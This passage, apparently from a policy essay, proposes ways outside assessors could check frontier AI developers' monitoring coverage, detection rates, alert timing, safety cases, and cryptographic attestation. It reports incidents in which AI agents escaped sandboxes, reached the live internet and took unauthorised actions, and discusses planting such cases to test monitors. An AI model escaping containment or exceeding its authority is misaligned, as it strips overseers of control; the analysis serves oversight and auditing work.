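With these numbers, the monitor reads 98 percent of requests but can stop the task in only 80 percent. The claim is false as worded, and readers can see by how much. If the company published only the 98 percent figure, readers would not know that the monitor cannot stop the task in 20 percent of requests.

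The total number of requests should come from metering records, because the monitor's own records leave out any request that never reached the monitor. The company uses metering records to bill customers and enforce limits, so it has good reason to keep them accurate. If they show 10 million tool-using requests in a week and the monitor has records of 9.6 million, 400,000 went unmonitored.

OpenAI has built something similar for its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which gives every research job an ID and checks it before the model can produce output. If Control Room fails, the jobs can't run. An assessor could compare the list of IDs with the monitoring records and find any job that had no monitor. But Control Room covers only research systems, so the count for customers would have to come from metering.

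A company might object that the table could show rivals where its business comes from. It could leave out the totals and publish ranges, such as "15 to 20 percent". Attackers would learn little about Astra from the table, because OpenAI already documents which interfaces have gaps. If an assessor finds an undocumented gap, she should give the company a short, fixed time to close it before she publishes.

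#### Drawing the sample

Next, the assessor checks whether the published shares are right. The company first finalizes its list of a week's requests, and then she chooses which ones to examine. If she chose before the list was final, or if the company chose for her, the records she examined could be tidier than the rest.

She should draw 1,000 requests from each interface, because a single random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 from an interface with 2 percent of the traffic. She then checks whether each request has a monitoring record with the right time and model version. If all 1,000 from an interface do, she can be 95 percent confident that less than about 0.3 percent of its requests are unmonitored.

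An outside reviewer can check the monitor without invading customers' privacy. To check its coverage, she needs each request's number, interface, tool, time and verdict, but not the conversations themselves. To judge whether a verdict was right, she needs some content, which she can get from customers who agree to take part.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their content. OpenAI can still count their requests if its contracts let it keep a record that each one occurred. To test detection on these accounts, the assessor can open one and keep her own copy of what the agent did.

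#### Planting cases

A monitor can read a request and still miss what is wrong with it, so the assessor needs to test the monitor on cases where she knows an agent exceeded its authority. She can set tasks in which models are known to do this, such as AISI's simulated hacking exercise, or feed the monitor recorded behaviour from real incidents. Ordering an agent to misbehave would not produce such a case, because the agent would only be following instructions. She should run these tests on every interface, without telling the staff who handle alerts when to expect them.

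OpenAI has run a test of this kind. The Tribune reports that in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the upgraded monitoring could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident closely before upgrading the monitoring, so cases its engineers have never seen would be a harder test.

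Suppose the monitor catches 170 of 200 planted cases. Its estimated detection rate on cases like these is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 89 percent. The interval is wider for a single interface because there are fewer cases. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 cases on one interface, the estimated rate is 90 percent, with an interval of about 79 to 96 percent. The company should publish these intervals, or readers will treat small differences between interfaces as real.

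OpenAI can also use the findings of a thorough AI reviewer to estimate how much its lightweight classifiers miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the classifiers screen activity first, and that OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of what they pass.

Imagine that in one month the classifiers correctly flag 2,000 troubling cases and let a million other pieces of activity through. The reviewer reads 50,000 of those and finds 12 more troubling cases. Since it read one in 20, the classifiers probably missed about 240 and caught 2,000 out of 2,240, or 89 percent. Because 12 is a small number, the true figure could be from about 83 to 94 percent. It could be lower still if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the classifiers, so planted cases are still necessary.

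OpenAI would lose almost nothing by publishing this estimate. It wouldn't cover frontier reinforcement learning runs or OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, which skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

#### Timing the alert

In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. An alert could meet that target even if an intrusion had gone undetected for two days. OpenAI should instead measure the delay from the agent's first unauthorised action.

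The Tribune gives better timings for the September incident in which a model reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced afterwards, can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Even with Control Room in place and an instant decision to stop the job, the agent could have run for up to about 18 and a half minutes. At one action every ten seconds, it could have taken about 110 actions.

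Publishing the share of planted cases that the monitor caught within one, ten and 30 minutes, counting misses as failures in all three, would be more useful than publishing an average delay. An average would hide the slow cases and leave out the missed ones.

#### Keeping the numbers honest

Once a company has to publish a figure, it has reasons to improve the figure without improving the monitor. It could decide that looking up a web page doesn't count as using a tool. It could flag nearly everything, which would raise the detection rate but overwhelm the staff with false alarms. It could also train the monitor on the planted cases.

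The assessor can limit this by fixing the definitions in advance, publishing the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate, and writing new cases for every round. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures for similar reasons. Common definitions would also help. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi mentions plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a safety standards body by early 2027, which could define what counts as tool use.

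The company should also give notice before it launches a new tool-using product, adds an exception or replaces the monitor, and the old figures should lapse until someone measures again. OpenAI's always-on "dots" appeared less than a month after Astra's launch, so a yearly check done at launch would already have been out of date.

The check would cost far less than the monitoring itself. A script can match several thousand log entries, and a small team could probably prepare 200 cases in a few weeks. The burden would be heavier for a small developer, so it makes sense to ask for the full check only for models rated High or above.

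### How a safety case connects the evidence

Even good monitoring figures don't establish that a model is safe to release. That conclusion also needs an argument from the figures, which a safety case sets out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context, so a safety case for Astra as a chat assistant would need more work before it covered an agent that runs all night.

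Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI safety cases could serve both governments and companies that regulate themselves.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse risk. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to do the harm (an inability case) or that its safeguards keep a dangerous model's risk tolerably low (a control case). Given Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI can hardly make an inability case for cyberattacks, so it needs a control case.

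OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI developers can yet match aviation's rigour, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

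Some of its guidelines are specific enough to check. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. An assessor could look for these reviews and pauses in the company's records. If managers had approved 200 runs without a veto, she would want to read a few cases to see whether the reviews were serious.

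But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They don't supply the missing argument for releasing Astra to customers. thezvi thought full implementation would be "miles ahead" of present practice, but doubted whether it would be enough.

#### A published example for misuse

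Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what a control case could look like. Their invented developer wants to establish that an AI assistant adds less than a certain amount of expected harm, and relies on three claims:

- the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm;
- the tests of the safeguards err on the side of caution, and the company corrects any dangerous rise in risk within a month;
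- the safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is on sale.

To support the second claim, experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how long each tester needs. Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes.

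The developer then estimates the yearly harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and without any assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

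In this model, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 requests. At ten requests a day, that takes 30 days with an unrestricted AI model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers will give up before then.

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success does $500 million of damage. These numbers are invented. If the average chance of success is 1 percent without AI, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An unrestricted assistant raises the chance to 10 percent and the expected harm to $1 billion. Safeguards reduce the chance to 2 percent and the expected harm to $200 million, so the assistant adds $100 million a year. If the company's limit on added harm is $150 million a year, it can release the model.

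#### Where an outsider could attack it

Every step of the calculation is visible, so a critic can overturn the conclusion by disputing a single number. For example, if the testers were less skilled than real attackers and the true chance of success is 3 percent instead of 2, the assistant adds $200 million and the company shouldn't release it.

For a cyber-capable model, the month allowed for corrections is the weakest part. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, the risk passes the limit three months after someone finds a universal jailbreak, so a correction within a month comes in time. They assume that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks, but Astra needed less than two days for its browser attack. An attacker with a working jailbreak might finish before the company starts to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of fast attacks.

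The focus on novices is another problem. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, while a ransomware gang may have years of experience and millions of dollars. A company would need a separate argument for such a gang, with more skilled testers and a different estimate of how long the attackers would persist.

Cyberattacks also take many forms, so no set of test requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with anything worse. But much of the borderline work in cybersecurity is dual-use, and Astra's safeguards deliberately allow some of it. Testers would get help with the allowed tasks at once, so the developer would learn little about whether the safeguards block dangerous requests.

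The case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a long-running model that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. The failures concerned the model's own actions, so they are most relevant to a safety case about unauthorised behaviour.

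"Expert assessment" is the main evidence for several claims in the example, including that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are cautious. An outsider should ask who the experts were, whether they worked for the company, and how far their estimates differed. If five experts put the number of yearly attempts at 5, 10, 20, 80 and 300, a conclusion based on 20 is fragile.

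The last claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, depends largely on the developer's own procedures. Developers have replaced commitments before, so a critic could reasonably ask for a binding promise to withdraw the model if the safeguards lapse.

A company could publish most of a safety case, including the claims, the calculation and the ranges of the estimates. Only the assessor would see the harmful requests and the testers' methods. Attackers would learn roughly how long the company thinks an attack would take, but not how to speed it up.

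### Hashes, attestation and enclaves

Some technical tools can reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

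Before testing its next model, OpenAI could write down which results would lead it to rate the model Critical, and publish only a hash of that document. After launch it would publish the document itself, and anyone could confirm in seconds that the text hadn't changed. An outside tester could do the same with 500 secret prompts, to show that she didn't choose them after seeing the model's answers.

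The hash shows that the document existed in that form when the company published the hash, but not that the company followed the document or that the threshold was sensible. A dishonest company could publish ten hashes for ten thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so companies should have to reveal the document behind every hash they publish. If the document is short and predictable, the company needs to add some random text before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could hash every likely threshold until they found the match.

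Hashes can also protect logs. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them. Outsiders would still have to trust that OpenAI had set up the storage properly. If OpenAI also published one combined hash of each day's records, an assessor could detect later changes. With a structure called a Merkle tree, the company can prove that a single record belongs to a set of a million by revealing about 20 other hashes and none of the other records. But if it left a record out before making the hash, the assessor couldn't detect the omission from the hash and would still need the metering count.

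Software developers have used hashes for decades, and an AI company could start using them for its plans tomorrow.

Another problem is that AISI may test one version of a model while customers get another. Attestation addresses this by having a chip in the server sign a statement containing the hash of the software the server has loaded. If the hash covers the model's weights, a tester can check that the server answering her queries has loaded the same weights she tested before launch.

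This wouldn't prove that she was getting the same safeguards. The classifiers, account rules and monitors may run on other machines, each of which would need its own attestation. The company can also change an account's settings without touching the model, and other customers' requests may go to servers she never checks. Even a harmless update changes the hash, so someone has to keep a public list of approved versions.

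Attestation is in commercial use, but for simpler purposes. Apple uses a form of it for AI requests from its phones, which send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. A frontier developer would have to extend this to many layers of safeguards that change every week.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An assessor could put her secret test into an enclave and the company its secret model. Both would receive only the score, so the company couldn't train on the questions and the assessor couldn't copy the weights. Combined with attestation, this would show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. It wouldn't show whether the test was any good or how the model behaves with customers.

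Enclaves also have security weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, and an AI developer often controls the building where the hardware is kept. Using a neutral data centre would help. Researchers have demonstrated the method with small models, but a frontier model is much harder to enclose because it runs across many chips. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make audits possible at the two highest assurance levels, and enclaves are an obvious candidate for that work.

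Checking OpenAI's perplexity figures would be a good first use of enclaves. Several labs could run their models on the same secret text inside enclaves, and outsiders could compare the scores without seeing any weights. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.
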